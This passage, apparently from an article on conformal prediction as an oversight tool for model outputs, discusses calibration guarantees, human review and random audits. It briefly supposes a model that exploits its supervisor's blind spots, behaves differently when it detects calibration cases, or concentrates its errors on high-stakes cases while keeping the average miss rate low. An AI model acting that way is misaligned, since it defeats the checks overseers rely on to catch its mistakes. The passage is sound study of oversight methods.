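The problem is harder when the model adapts to the check. If a developer trains the model further and rewards it for outputs that the system accepts, the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds, because the threshold was calibrated on the old model's outputs. Recalibrating with the same supervisor restores the guarantee only for the supervisor's labels. The training also favoured answers that the supervisor approves, whether right or wrong, so the model may now make more of the mistakes that the supervisor misses.

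Recalibrating on a random sample of the new model's outputs with correct labels would restore the guarantee, because the rank argument works for any fixed model. The guarantee fails again if the model can distinguish calibration cases from deployment cases and behaves differently on them. The calibration and deployment scores then have different distributions, and a larger calibration set does not correct the difference.

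Adaptive conformal inference, described earlier, handles some of this if it gets correct labels, but it controls only the average miss rate. A model could keep that rate within 10% and still make all its mistakes on the most consequential cases.

### Prediction sets as an oversight tool

These methods make the most sense when a person cannot check every output but can label a few hundred correctly. The user chooses an error limit instead of guessing a confidence cut-off, and the guarantee doesn't depend on knowing how the model works. A poor model usually leads to more human review, as with the OPT-13B answers. The methods can also cut costs. With an 80% agreement target, Jung and colleagues' cascade judged 78% of the chatbot pairs at about a fifth of GPT-4's cost.

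Besides flagging a case for review, a prediction set shows the reviewer which labels remain plausible. If it narrows ten possible treatments to two, a clinician can choose between them based on side effects or cost. However, a set can meet its coverage target and still include poor treatments, so the benefit depends on how well the clinician chooses.

The main objection is that the rule sends people the cases where the model is unsure, while the most dangerous errors may be confident ones. This matters most when the supervisor is another model that misses the same errors. Human reviewers would never see the confident errors unless they also received a random sample of accepted outputs.

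Random checks find frequent errors much more easily than rare ones. If reviewers check 300 accepted outputs and find no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is still 1%. Among a million accepted outputs, that allows up to 10,000 errors. Whether this is tolerable depends on how much harm each error can do, but a misfiled complaint and a missed threat count equally in all of these guarantees.
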